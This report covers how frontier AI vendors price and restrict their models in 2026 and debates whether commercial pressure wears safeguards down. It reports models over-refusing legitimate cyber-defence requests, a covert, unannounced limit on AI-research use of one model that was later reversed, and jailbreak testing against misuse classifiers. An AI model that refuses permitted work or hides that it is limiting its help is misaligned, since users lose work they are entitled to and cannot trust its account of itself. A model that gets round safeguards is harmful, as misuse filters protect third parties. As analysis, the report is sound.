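# Business demand for frontier AI after capability news, and whether vendors' safeguards withstand commercial pressure

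## How frontier models are sold and restricted

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few vendors develop these models and sell access to them, including Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT and the GPT models) and Google (Gemini). Businesses use frontier models to write software, analyse accounts and do research, and some now leave a model to work alone for days.

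Some of the abilities that businesses pay for are dual use, meaning they can serve both attack and defense. A model that can find flaws in a bank's software for the bank can also find them for a thief. Vendors therefore limit what customers can do with their strongest models. These limits, or safeguards, range from filters on questions about viruses to a decision not to sell the model at all.

The company that sets these limits also depends on selling the model, and for the most part no law requires it to set them. People disagree about whether the limits hold when customers want more. Most of the evidence comes from 2026, when vendors withheld some models, sold others with filters and delayed their successors. Anthropic's arrangements are the best documented.

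### Subscriptions, tokens and clouds

The simplest way to buy a model is by subscription, which gives each person an allowance of use for a fixed monthly fee. Anthropic sells Claude this way to individuals and companies. Its Max plan, for heavy individual users, starts at $100 a month, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. OpenAI includes its strongest model, GPT-6 Astra, in its existing subscription allowances and sells extra credits to users who run out, as The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra; Claims Lead Over Claude Fable 5.1* reported.

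A subscription does not guarantee access to the newest model. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it planned to include the model in subscriptions for only two weeks, then charge extra for it until it had enough computing capacity. A customer who cannot get a model may therefore lack access because of limited capacity rather than a safety rule, and it can be hard for the customer to tell which.

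Companies that build AI into their own software usually pay by the token instead. OpenAI defines tokens as small units of information that its models process and generate. In English text, a token is on average a little shorter than a word. The customer's software sends requests through an application programming interface (API), and the vendor charges a higher rate for the tokens the model generates (output) than for the tokens it receives (input). Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

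Suppose a company has Fable 5.2 overhaul a large program. The model has to go back to the same files again and again, so the job might take 500 million input tokens and 20 million output tokens:

500 × $8 + 20 × $40 = $4,000 + $800 = $4,800

The same job would have cost $6,000 at the previous version's rates of $10 and $50. In practice, much of the input is text the model has already processed, and Anthropic charges only $0.20 per million tokens to reread it from a temporary store. If 450 of the 500 million input tokens are rereads, the bill falls to about $1,290, excluding any charge for storing the text. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* price sheet has a similar structure, with rates of $10 and $50, half price for jobs that can wait, and a surcharge for very long prompts. OpenAI also caps how many requests a customer may send per minute and raises the cap automatically as the customer spends more.

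These sums are small compared with wages. Stripe, a payments company, told Anthropic that Fable 5 had converted a program of 50 million lines in one day, a job Stripe estimated would take a team more than two months by hand. This is a customer testimonial in Anthropic's launch announcement, so it probably shows the model at its best, but it explains why companies want early access.

When customers pay by use, a vendor's income also depends closely on what it permits. Businesses that pay this way provided about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, or $13.1 billion, according to the company's share filing (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Many of these customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic, meanwhile, has committed to at least $475 billion of future computing purchases, and it must pay for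 much of this no matter how little its customers use. It has been trying to move large customers to multi-year contracts with minimum spending. Until it succeeds, a business that finds a restriction too burdensome can switch to another vendor.

The third channel is resale. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Claude models through their cloud services, where many companies already have accounts and keep their data. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue passes through these marketplaces, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, and its five largest customers account for about a quarter. The cloud companies keep a share of what the customer pays, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, although Anthropic books the full amount as revenue. Amazon and Google also own stakes in Anthropic and supply its computing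 power, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, and they compete with it for users. OpenAI sells GPT-6 Astra through Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds.

### The restrictions, in the order a customer meets them

A vendor can keep a model to itself. This is the surest way to prevent customers from misusing it, but the vendor earns nothing from a model it paid to train, and businesses that could have used the model lose out too. The decision is also very hard for outsiders to judge, because they cannot try the model and have to take the vendor's word for how dangerous it is.

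A vendor can also release a model only to selected partners. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and offered it only to organisations that defend or maintain critical software, under a scheme called Project Glasswing. Companies could not apply. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, announced in *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) that its account teams would contact the organisations on an "initial allow-list". Gerstenhaber (2026), in *Claude Mythos Preview*, described a similar private preview for a select group of Google Cloud customers. Anthropic later added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page. The companies left out lose the most, especially if a competitor is on the list. The vendor loses sales too, though it can charge the selected partners more. Mythos Preview cost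 over twice as much per token as Fable 5. Partners can see how well the model works, but only the vendor and whoever it consults can explain why one company is on the list and another is not.

Under trusted access, by contrast, customers apply for a model with fewer safeguards and get it if they pass the vetting. Anthropic runs one such programme for security teams and another for life scientists. Its Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model at the same basic price, but Mythos has fewer filters and is for vetted customers. Applicants therefore face extra paperwork and waiting, while the vendor pays for the vetting. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), OpenAI also gives unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners. Approved customers can compare the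 restricted and unrestricted versions, but only the vendor has the records to check whether the vetting keeps out the wrong people.

General release means offering a model to any paying customer. The main safeguard for these models is the classifier, a separate AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Fable 5 was Anthropic's first general release in what it calls the Mythos class, which covers models at least as capable as Mythos Preview. Fable 5's classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a rival model on another model's answers).

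When a classifier blocks a request, the customer gets either a refusal or a fallback, in which a less capable model answers instead. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes the process. The classifiers check the user's message and everything else the model takes in, including files and search results, so a document can trigger a block even when the question is innocent. In Anthropic's own apps, a blocked request normally goes to an older Opus model, and the user sees a notice. API customers have to set up the fallback themselves; until they do, the answer stops. Anthropic refuses some requests outright, such as attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning. OpenAI's public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses the more advanced offensive cybersecurity requests, according to tbreak.

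Classifiers mostly burden customers who do harmless work in sensitive fields. Vendors deliberately accept some false positives, which are harmless requests that the classifier blocks. They set a safety margin, blocking a band of probably harmless requests in order to miss fewer harmful ones. At launch, Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards came into play in fewer than 5% of sessions, but most requests about biology and chemistry fell back to the weaker model. A drug company would therefore have met the filter often and a law firm rarely. As of September 2026, Anthropic also charged for requests in biology, distillation and AI development that it stopped before any answer, but not for those in cybersecurity. It said the charge was meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards.

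Users can see what a classifier blocks if the vendor tells them. The day after the launch, Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic had covertly limited the use of Fable 5 for AI research, and had withdrawn that policy after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". Anthropic still restricts a narrow set of AI development tasks, but now notifies the user.

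It is harder to see what a classifier fails to block. A jailbreak gets a model to give help that its safeguards should block, and a universal jailbreak does so across a wide range of requests. Anthropic reported that outside testers had found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 in more than 1,000 hours of a paid search for flaws, but also that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short trial. These results are better evidence than a vendor's assurance because people with a reason to break the filter tried to, though the results still reached the public through the vendor.

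Some misuse shows up only across many requests that each look innocent, so vendors monitor stored traffic to catch it. Under Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company by default keeps prompts and answers for at least 30 days for every model that it designates as needing extra safeguards, including when a customer buys through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. This conflicts with zero data retention, a contract term under which the vendor keeps no copy of a customer's prompts and answers. The policy burdens both businesses with duties of confidentiality and the vendor. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the policy "carries real costs for us with customers". Customers can confirm that the rule exists but cannot see what the monitoring catches.

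The last restriction is the terms of use, which forbid certain purposes and let the vendor cut off a customer who breaks them. They barely affect honest customers. Enforcing them costs the vendor revenue, and Nolan's account of the share filing indicates roughly how much. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue in 2026 came from customers it later found to be violating its usage policies. The estimate covers violations of every severity, so it doesn't measure danger, but it does show that the vendor often enforces the terms after the customer has already paid.

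Most of these measures depend on the model running on computers that the vendor or its resellers control. The maker of an open-weight model publishes the model's numerical parameters for anyone to download. The decision to publish is the one that matters, because afterwards the maker cannot monitor use or cut anyone off, and a user with some skill can remove the built-in refusals.

### Why most restrictions are voluntary

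Most of the measures above are voluntary restrictions, meaning limits that a vendor sets for itself and can change without breaking a law. Anthropic (2026) names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the codes of practice under the European Union's AI Act as rules that have begun to require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Vendors subject to these rules still choose most of their filters, partners and retention periods. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also balance its stockholders' financial interests against a public purpose, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), but that duty does not require any particular safeguard. The customer, however, is bound by contract to whatever rules the vendor sets. The clear exception to voluntary restriction in 2026 was a US government order that took Fable 5 off the market in June.

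Vendors publish two kinds of document in place of law. One is the safety framework, a policy that sets out in advance which safeguards the vendor will apply at each level of capability. Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. In early versions of the policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if adequate safeguards were not ready, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic calls the policy voluntary and revises it often. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions, five of them from February to July 2026.

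A system card covers a single model. The vendor publishes it at release to report the results of its tests of what the model can do, how it behaves and how well the safeguards hold up. An outsider can compare the card with the vendor's policy to check whether the vendor kept to that policy. But the vendor writes both documents and decides which tests to describe.

### Chronology, February to December 2026

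- **24 February:** Anthropic publishes version 3.0 of its safety framework.
- **7 April:** Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview, for selected partners only.
- **9 June:** Anthropic puts Claude Fable 5 on general release, and gives Mythos 5 to partners.
- **12 June:** The US government bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic suspends them for everyone.
- **1 July:** Fable 5 returns, a day after the government lifted its order, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).
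- **Summer:** OpenAI releases GPT-5.6, whose Sol version OpenAI describes as its frontier cyber-capable model before Astra.
- **1 September:** Fable 5.1 goes on general release, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).
- **3 September:** OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, first for customers in Daybreak, its cybersecurity programme, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026).
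- **26 October:** Anthropic files publicly to sell shares, having submitted a confidential draft on 1 June.
- **9 November:** Anthropic designates Fable 5.2, its next general release, as a covered model.
- **30 November:** Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announces in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model and a pause in general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve.

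## Four views of what commerce does to safeguards

Hardly anyone disputes that vendors are under commercial pressure. In February 2026, Dario Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Anthropic faced "an incredible amount" of it and that the company's safety work made things even harder, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (2026).

Some former lab employees and watchdog groups expect commercial pressure to wear safeguards down. Vendors tend to answer that safety helps them sell. Several competitors and researchers think the vendor's restrictions were good for its business all along. Others object to a private company setting such limits at all, however well it sets them. Some people hold two of these views.

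### Commerce wears safeguards down

The argument is that vendors who adjust their filters in response to feedback will mostly hear reasons to loosen them. If a classifier wrongly blocks an engineer who is repairing a bank's software, the engineer notices within seconds, complains to the vendor and may take the work to a competitor. If the classifier wrongly lets a thief's request through, the thief doesn't complain and the vendor may never find out. The loss falls on the bank and its depositors, who may not be the vendor's customers.

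How much blocking hinders legitimate users is fairly easy to measure. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) covers 2,390 conversations from an authorised cyber-defence competition, in which every request was legitimate. The models refused 12.2% of them. They refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", but only 11.2% of equivalent requests without them. A model with a strong emphasis on safety refused 19.5% of requests and an open-source model 6.6%, so a defender could have avoided about two-thirds of refusals by switching from the first to the second.

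The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes a market failure. Companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and many harms from AI fall on third parties. The report gives the example of sexual imagery made without consent, which harms the victim in a way that the product's price doesn't reflect. A company that delays a release for more testing also risks losing market share to a less cautious rival.

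Lawsuits could in principle make vendors pay for the harm their systems cause. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), there is little sign that the major developers would be too poor to pay damages, a common worry with dangerous industries. But when harm arises from many AI systems interacting, a victim would struggle to prove which developer caused it, so under present law the developer would probably escape liability.

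In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026), a dean at Tufts University's Fletcher School, found the same gap in Anthropic's prospectus. He writes that about 30% of the filing deals with risks, including catastrophes and rogue agents, but only with how they might harm Anthropic. He and the charity Oxfam have compiled a register of 103 AI risks that records who was harmed, and he wants Anthropic to publish a similar statement for the public.

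Even without any harm to outsiders, a vendor may spend too little on safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled a vendor that sells access to several competing firms. The vendor first decides how much safety training to do. Each firm then bargains with the vendor over its fee, adds safety training of its own if it wishes, and decides how much to produce. A firm's cost per unit of output is

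c = a + b / n^β

Here n is the effective amount of safety-training data, and a is the cost with a perfectly trained model. The second term is the extra cost of accidents, where b sets its size and β sets how quickly it shrinks with more training. The firms get the saving, and the vendor recovers only what it can through the fee.

Suppose another $1 million of training would save the firms $1.6 million in accidents, and the vendor can capture half of that saving. The vendor would spend $1 million to earn $800,000, so it doesn't do the training, even though it and the firms together would have gained $600,000. Tsoy concludes that the vendor may underinvest for this reason. The model covers errors such as a chatbot's bad legal advice, but not catastrophes. It also assumes that the firms bear the whole cost of accidents. Where outsiders bear it instead, the firms also have little reason to pay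 for prevention, and the shortfall in investment is probably larger.

Competition adds to the problem. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, argued in January 2025 that even if a lab wants to be responsible, its rivals can cut corners to catch up, which pushes everyone to go faster. Fortune (2025) reported his warning in the same week that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to bring forward some releases in response to a strong model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Theorists have modelled this effect since at least 2016, according to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). If Adler is right, even a careful vendor may loosen a limit it believes in to avoid losing customers to a rival that never had it.

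Some current employees of the companies agree. Samuel Marks, who leads an AI oversight team at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that developers keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. He was speaking personally, in support of Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic and had earlier worked at OpenAI. Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026). Their complaint is more about the speed of development than about filters, but holding a model back is also a costly safeguard.

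Zoë Hitzig, who resigned from OpenAI in February 2026 over its plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT, explained more clearly how commerce might wear safeguards down. OpenAI had promised to label the ads and keep them from influencing answers. Hitzig did not expect the promise to last, because the new business would create "strong incentives to override its own rules", as Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) reported. The same reasoning applies to misuse filters, because a company can make a sincere promise and then build a source of income that depends on relaxing it.

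The same week, Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote a letter describing constant pressure to set aside what mattered most. A Guardian editorial took the resignation as a sign that even firms founded on restraint struggle to resist the pull of profit, and compared AI with tobacco and pharmaceuticals. Letters like these are good evidence of what some insiders believe, but they may not be representative, because contented employees seldom publish them.

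### Safety and sales support each other

When a blocked engineer complains, vendors can reasonably reply that they might never have sold the model without its filters. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026), written for companies that buy technology, describes Fable 5 as the withheld Mythos Preview with guardrails. Forrester's analysts also thought that a company about to sell shares was never going to withhold its best model indefinitely. If they are right, the filters let Anthropic earn money from most uses of the model while blocking the most dangerous ones.

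A vendor in this position also has a commercial reason to improve its filters. If it can remove false positives without letting more harmful requests through, honest customers get a better product and the public is no less safe. Falling back to a weaker model instead of refusing is a partial remedy for false positives. At the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic argued that an answer from its weaker Opus model was a far better experience than a refusal.

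Many business customers also want safety out of self-interest. Anthropic's sales sheet *Your partner in safer, more responsible AI* presents safety as a core part of companies' AI strategies across industries, though this mainly shows what Anthropic thinks will persuade buyers. Tsoy's model gives a reason to expect such demand. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs than its competitors and can take sales from them, so competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's total profits. In Tsoy's example of travel agencies with chatbots, an agency's reputation suffers if its chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, so the agency is willing to pay for a safer model.

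This works best for harms that the customer would suffer. A travel agency has much less reason to pay for a filter that stops strangers from asking about viruses. Executives at Anthropic and OpenAI have tried to address this problem by arguing that safety and capability don't inherently conflict. According to Nolan, they contend that more powerful models tend to follow their users' intentions better, although the consequences can be worse when they don't. If so, some of the work that makes a model useful also makes it safer. But that work would not stop the model from helping a user with bad intentions, as misuse filters are meant to do.

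A larger claim is that sales fund a careful company's place at the frontier, and with it whatever influence the company has on the rest of the industry. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic explained that it was founded in the belief that AI might matter as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions, and without confidence that this would go well. Coxon, though a critic, summarised why former colleagues at Anthropic build the technology anyway. They believe no rival will act as responsibly as they will, so they have the best chance of working out how to build very powerful AI safely. Amodei has added the commercial argument that a company that sits out the competition will lose and cease to exist.

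Supporters hope for a "race to the top", in which rivals copy the careful company's practices to avoid looking worse. They can point to the safety frameworks that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted soon after Anthropic's. In *Two Anthropics*, a commentary on the company, Dubach objects that similar frameworks don't prove that Anthropic caused the change, since all the vendors faced the same pressure from regulators. Dubach thinks safety will more likely remain a constraint on Anthropic's ability to compete.

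OpenAI makes a related claim about its own influence. *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists industry and standards bodies the company takes part in, including the Frontier Model Forum, which it helped found. The company aims to turn what it learns at the frontier into open practices that governments and other companies can use. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has also argued that making future AI safer will take more powerful AI. A company that accepts this has a safety reason, as well as a commercial one, to keep developing models.

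### Restrictions serve the vendor

On a podcast in April 2026, Altman called Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview "clearly incredible marketing". According to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026), he likened it to announcing that you have built a bomb, then offering the people below a shelter for $100 million. He also suggested that some people in technology use safety concerns to justify keeping AI in the hands of a small group.

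The joke implies that a vendor that warns of a model's danger also tells buyers how powerful the model is, and that a short list of approved customers makes a place on it more valuable. Altman has a commercial interest as a competitor, and OpenAI also gives its least restricted cyber models only to vetted users, but his argument can still be sound.

Yao Xu and four colleagues developed it at greater length in Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). The paper examines Anthropic's call on 4 June 2026 for AI laboratories to coordinate a slowdown or pause. Anthropic had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion in late May, and had submitted a draft share filing three days before the call. Xu and colleagues regard safety as the main thing that sets Anthropic's brand apart and an important source of its valuation, so an appeal about safety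 just before a share sale made commercial sense.

They also noticed that investors could read Anthropic's evidence as a sign that the company was ahead. Anthropic had reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its internal repositories as of May, and offered this as a sign that AI might soon improve itself without much human help. The call for a pause also put little burden on Anthropic at the time, because it was conditional on well-resourced laboratories in several countries stopping too. Anthropic released Fable 5 five days later.

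The Fudan paper extends this reading to Anthropic's limits on military use, which it treats as part of the company's brand. That is harder to accept, because Anthropic itself put the cost of the resulting dispute at billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. A company might still judge that its reputation was worth that much.

Other critics think the restrictions are aimed at rivals. The Fudan paper cites David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, who accused Anthropic of using talk of risk to get rules that would suppress cheaper open-source models. It also cites Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, who asked whether a pause was meant to freeze Anthropic's position or to give it time to develop further.

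Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, gives the most precise version of this view in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. He accepted that Anthropic was entitled to filter questions about cybersecurity and biology. Those filters were oversensitive, but users were notified when they intervened. Lambert objected to the hidden limits on AI development work. Anthropic said it imposed them because Fable 5 might help other developers build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards.

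Lambert asked why, in that case, Anthropic had not used a visible classifier and a fallback, as it did for biology. Some users in this field were Anthropic's competitors, and Lambert called the hidden limits "market entrenchment". Anthropic soon made the limits visible, but any vendor needs to explain why it treats a risk differently when the restriction would affect its rivals.

Lambert was also suspicious of Anthropic's complaints about distillation by rivals. He guessed that vendors could fully prevent it only by making their models less intelligent, which would weaken their business. If so, he argued, Anthropic should be open about that trade-off when it asks governments to act against Chinese developers.

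These critics' argument holds even if vendors are sincere, because a company can believe that its model is dangerous and still profit from saying so. A vendor's statements are therefore a poor guide to its motives, and restrictions that clearly cost it money are a somewhat better one. The argument also raises a different worry from Adler's, which is that a limit that benefits the vendor may last for years under commercial pressure whether or not it protects anyone else.

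### Vendors should not be the ones to decide

Someone can object to Anthropic choosing the filters even if they trust its motives and think the filters are well designed. Forrester tells its clients that Fable 5's safeguards are a control they depend on but don't operate. Anthropic decides what the filters cover and how sensitive they are, and so defines acceptable risk for research and security teams around the world, "without any real public governance structure". Some of those affected haven't chosen the model. A company's software supplier could switch to Fable 5 overnight, leaving the company dependent on safety practices it had never examined.

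The public has even less say. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no established way, before a model is released, to validate its developer's decision to accept a risk. Developers also know things outsiders don't, such as what went wrong during training and how a model did in internal tests, so even a government that wanted to challenge a developer's judgment might lack the evidence.

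One remedy is for outsiders to audit frontier models. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, founded the institute AVERI in January 2026 to promote such audits. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) summarised the idea as not letting AI companies assess their own models.

But audits that a company can decline or limit may not be enough. Alex Turner, Amber Scorah and Karl Koch argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) that under a voluntary system, a company shares what it wants and hides the rest. They had in mind OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers two days after it signed a White House accord promising to cooperate with outside evaluators. The three deny OpenAI's accusation that they mishandled sensitive information.

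Vendors often ask for common rules. In a June 2026 policy blueprint described in the Fudan paper, OpenAI wrote that elected governments, rather than any single company, should determine the pace and rules of AI development. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* asks the federal government to lead the testing of the most advanced systems and calls for their developers to meet clear requirements. Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic called in September for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" to coordinate the pace of development. Pachocki favours binding rules as well as voluntary steps.

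A vendor can have a sound commercial reason to want common rules. If a cautious vendor loses customers to less cautious rivals, a rule that binds every company removes much of that disadvantage. People who expect commerce to erode safeguards therefore often ask for common rules too. Adler told Nolan that the training pauses both companies announced that summer were a good first step, but that the industry needed predictable pacing that others could verify. In *Why the AI Race Undermines Safety*, a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, Adler also discussed international rules and audits before any company trains a superintelligent model.

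Some critics distrust the vendors' requests for regulation. In December 2025 an assessment by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of AI, concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Meta all lacked a comprehensive strategy for controlling the highly capable systems they were building. Max Tegmark, speaking for the institute, complained that American AI companies were lobbying against binding safety standards, according to Mexico Business News' *Major AI Labs Fall Short of Emerging Global Safety Standards* (2025). Sacks, by contrast, suspects that Anthropic wants regulation because it would hurt competitors. Both complaints could be true of a vendor that supports rules that mainly burden others and opposes rules that would burden itself, so it matters which rules a vendor asks for.

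Common rules also have drawbacks. In Tsoy's model, a legal minimum for safety increases spending on safety, but a strict enough minimum cuts profits so much that businesses adopt AI more slowly or the vendor leaves the market. And a legislature may take years to pass a law, while models improve noticeably from month to month.

### What each view predicts

The table lists the questions on which the views differ, in the order the following sections discuss them. Most of the people named above haven't made these predictions explicitly, but the predictions follow from their arguments. Objections to private decision-making are partly about legitimacy, so a vendor could not answer them just by keeping a safeguard in place. They also imply that vendors will settle similar cases differently and that outsiders will struggle to find out why.

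Several of the predictions are hard to distinguish using a single event. A vendor that relaxes a filter might be giving in to customers, or it might have learned to block fewer harmless requests. To tell which, one would need to know whether more harmful requests now get through. A vendor that refuses a lucrative contract might be acting on principle or protecting a valuable reputation, and the size of the loss is at least a clue to its motive.

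| Question | Commerce wears safeguards down | Safety and sales support each other | Restrictions serve the vendor | Vendors should not decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does news of a powerful model bring in buyers? | Yes, and their demand pushes the vendor to release sooner. | Yes, especially to vendors whose safeguards buyers trust. | Yes, and warnings of danger attract buyers too. | Yes, but buyers cannot check the vendor's claims. |
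| Does the vendor restrict models because of danger or for its own benefit? | Because of danger at first, but it lifts the limits too early. | Because of danger, and it lifts the limits as safeguards improve. | For its own benefit, with the tightest limits where rivals would gain. | Outsiders cannot tell, because the vendor holds the evidence. |
| What happens when filters block paying customers' work? | The vendor loosens the filters and accepts more risk. | The vendor makes the filters more accurate. | The vendor fixes the blocks that cost it sales and keeps those that hinder rivals. | Customers have nobody independent to appeal to. |
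| What happens when safety monitoring conflicts with confidentiality? | Large customers obtain exemptions. | The vendor keeps monitoring and adds privacy protections that customers accept. | The vendor keeps the monitoring that also helps its business. | The vendor and its customers settle the matter without the public. |
| Do promises to hold models back survive competition? | They weaken when a rival catches up. | They survive, and rivals make similar ones. | They survive while they cost the vendor little or slow its rivals. | They survive reliably only if a rule binds every vendor. |
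| What happens when a powerful customer demands fewer limits? | The vendor gives way if the contract is large enough. | The vendor refuses, because other customers value its reputation. | The vendor refuses only if the reputation is worth more than the contract. | Bargaining power settles a question that belongs to public law. |
| Can governments, auditors or courts hold the limits in place? | Yes, if they can impose costs that outweigh lost sales. | Yes, mostly by spreading what careful vendors already do. | Only in part, because large vendors shape the rules to suit themselves. | Yes, and better than private promises, if they have access and legal powers. |

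## Does news of a powerful model bring in buyers?

Under all four views, news of a powerful model should attract businesses, but the views differ on whether the attraction is the model's abilities, the warnings about its dangers or the vendor's reputation for care. Claude Mythos Preview is the most useful case because hardly any businesses could buy it in April and May 2026, although nearly all of them could read about it.

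### The rush for Mythos Preview

Anthropic withheld Mythos from general sale because it is good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On Tuesday 7 April, the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the biggest US banks to the Treasury. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reports that the two officials wanted to be sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions. Many of the executives were already in Washington for a meeting of the Financial Services Forum, an industry group. OODA Loop lists the heads of Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo among those who came. JPMorgan's Jamie Dimon could not attend.

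White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett confirmed the meeting on Fox News and said Bessent and Powell had gone through the cyber risks with the bankers, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). Anthropic had already been talking to the government about what the model could do in attack and defence. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell told clients that the meeting undoubtedly reflected those talks.

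Within two weeks, most of the banks at that meeting had the model. Reuters' *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks* (2026) gives the fullest account of which ones did. JPMorgan was the only bank that Anthropic had publicly named as a partner, but a source said Bank of America had also been one from the start. The heads of Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs said on earnings calls that their banks had access, and Citigroup was using the model for internal tests. Some banks without access asked whether Anthropic should widen it and whether JPMorgan had gained an advantage, and a source expected them to raise this with the Treasury.

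Interest was just as strong abroad. Christian Sewing, chief executive of Deutsche Bank, told journalists that "of course everyone is trying to gain access", though he thought Anthropic was right to limit it for now. Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026) reports that the Indian payment companies One97, Razorpay and Pine Labs pressed Anthropic for access so they could look for weaknesses in their own systems.

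Anthropic widened access gradually. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026) reported that Pip White, the company's head for northern Europe, said on 16 April that British financial institutions would get the model within a week. Four days later, senior banking and regulatory sources in Europe told Reuters they knew of no European institution that had it yet. Anthropic later added about 150 more organisations, which still left out nearly every business that might have wanted the model.

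### What the banks were after

The companies most often gave fear of attack as their motive, and they had grounds for it. In a letter of 15 April, the British government said its AI Security Institute had found Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model it had tested before. In *Much ado about Mythos*, a newsletter on AI in banking, Mousavizadeh and Ayles (2026) report that one banker with access said tests had already turned up about a year's worth of updates and repairs. Buck Rogers, a former security chief at the Bank of England, told them that Mythos had changed the pace of the risk more than the risk itself, and that organisations weren't built to keep up.

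A bank that fears hackers armed with Mythos might prefer that nobody had the model, but once the model exists, the bank wants to search its own software for flaws before the hackers do. Any other model that finds flaws equally well would serve, and Ted Pick, the head of Morgan Stanley, told analysts he expected competing products to follow. After a bank has repaired the worst flaws, fear gives it less reason to keep paying, so demand driven by fear may fade faster than demand for an everyday tool.

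It is hard to tell how much of the demand came from fear and how much from official pressure, because the Treasury meeting and the announcement fell on the same day. Mousavizadeh and Ayles point out that US and Canadian regulators held no emergency meetings with banks when OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025. In Europe, supervisors asked banks whether they understood the threat and could respond to it. A bank that had tested the model could give a much better answer than one that had only read about it. But official pressure can't explain all of the demand. JPMorgan and Bank of America were partners before the meeting, and the Indian payment companies don't answer to the US Treasury.

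Some banks also wanted a better tool for ordinary business reasons. Goldman's chief executive, David Solomon, talked about working with Anthropic and other suppliers to "harness frontier capabilities wherever it's possible". Pick told analysts not to overlook what AI could do for efficiency. The complaint about JPMorgan's advantage sounds like commercial rivalry, but it could also come from fear, since thieves may target whichever bank is slowest to fix its systems.

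Scarcity may also have added to demand. Mousavizadeh and Ayles thought that withholding the model had doubled as marketing, because people want what they can't have. They quote Michael Cembalest of J.P. Morgan Asset Management, who wrote that it sometimes felt like "an arsonist selling fire extinguishers". His complaint resembles Altman's joke about the bomb shelter, but he works for a bank that had the model, so a competitor's self-interest can't explain it.

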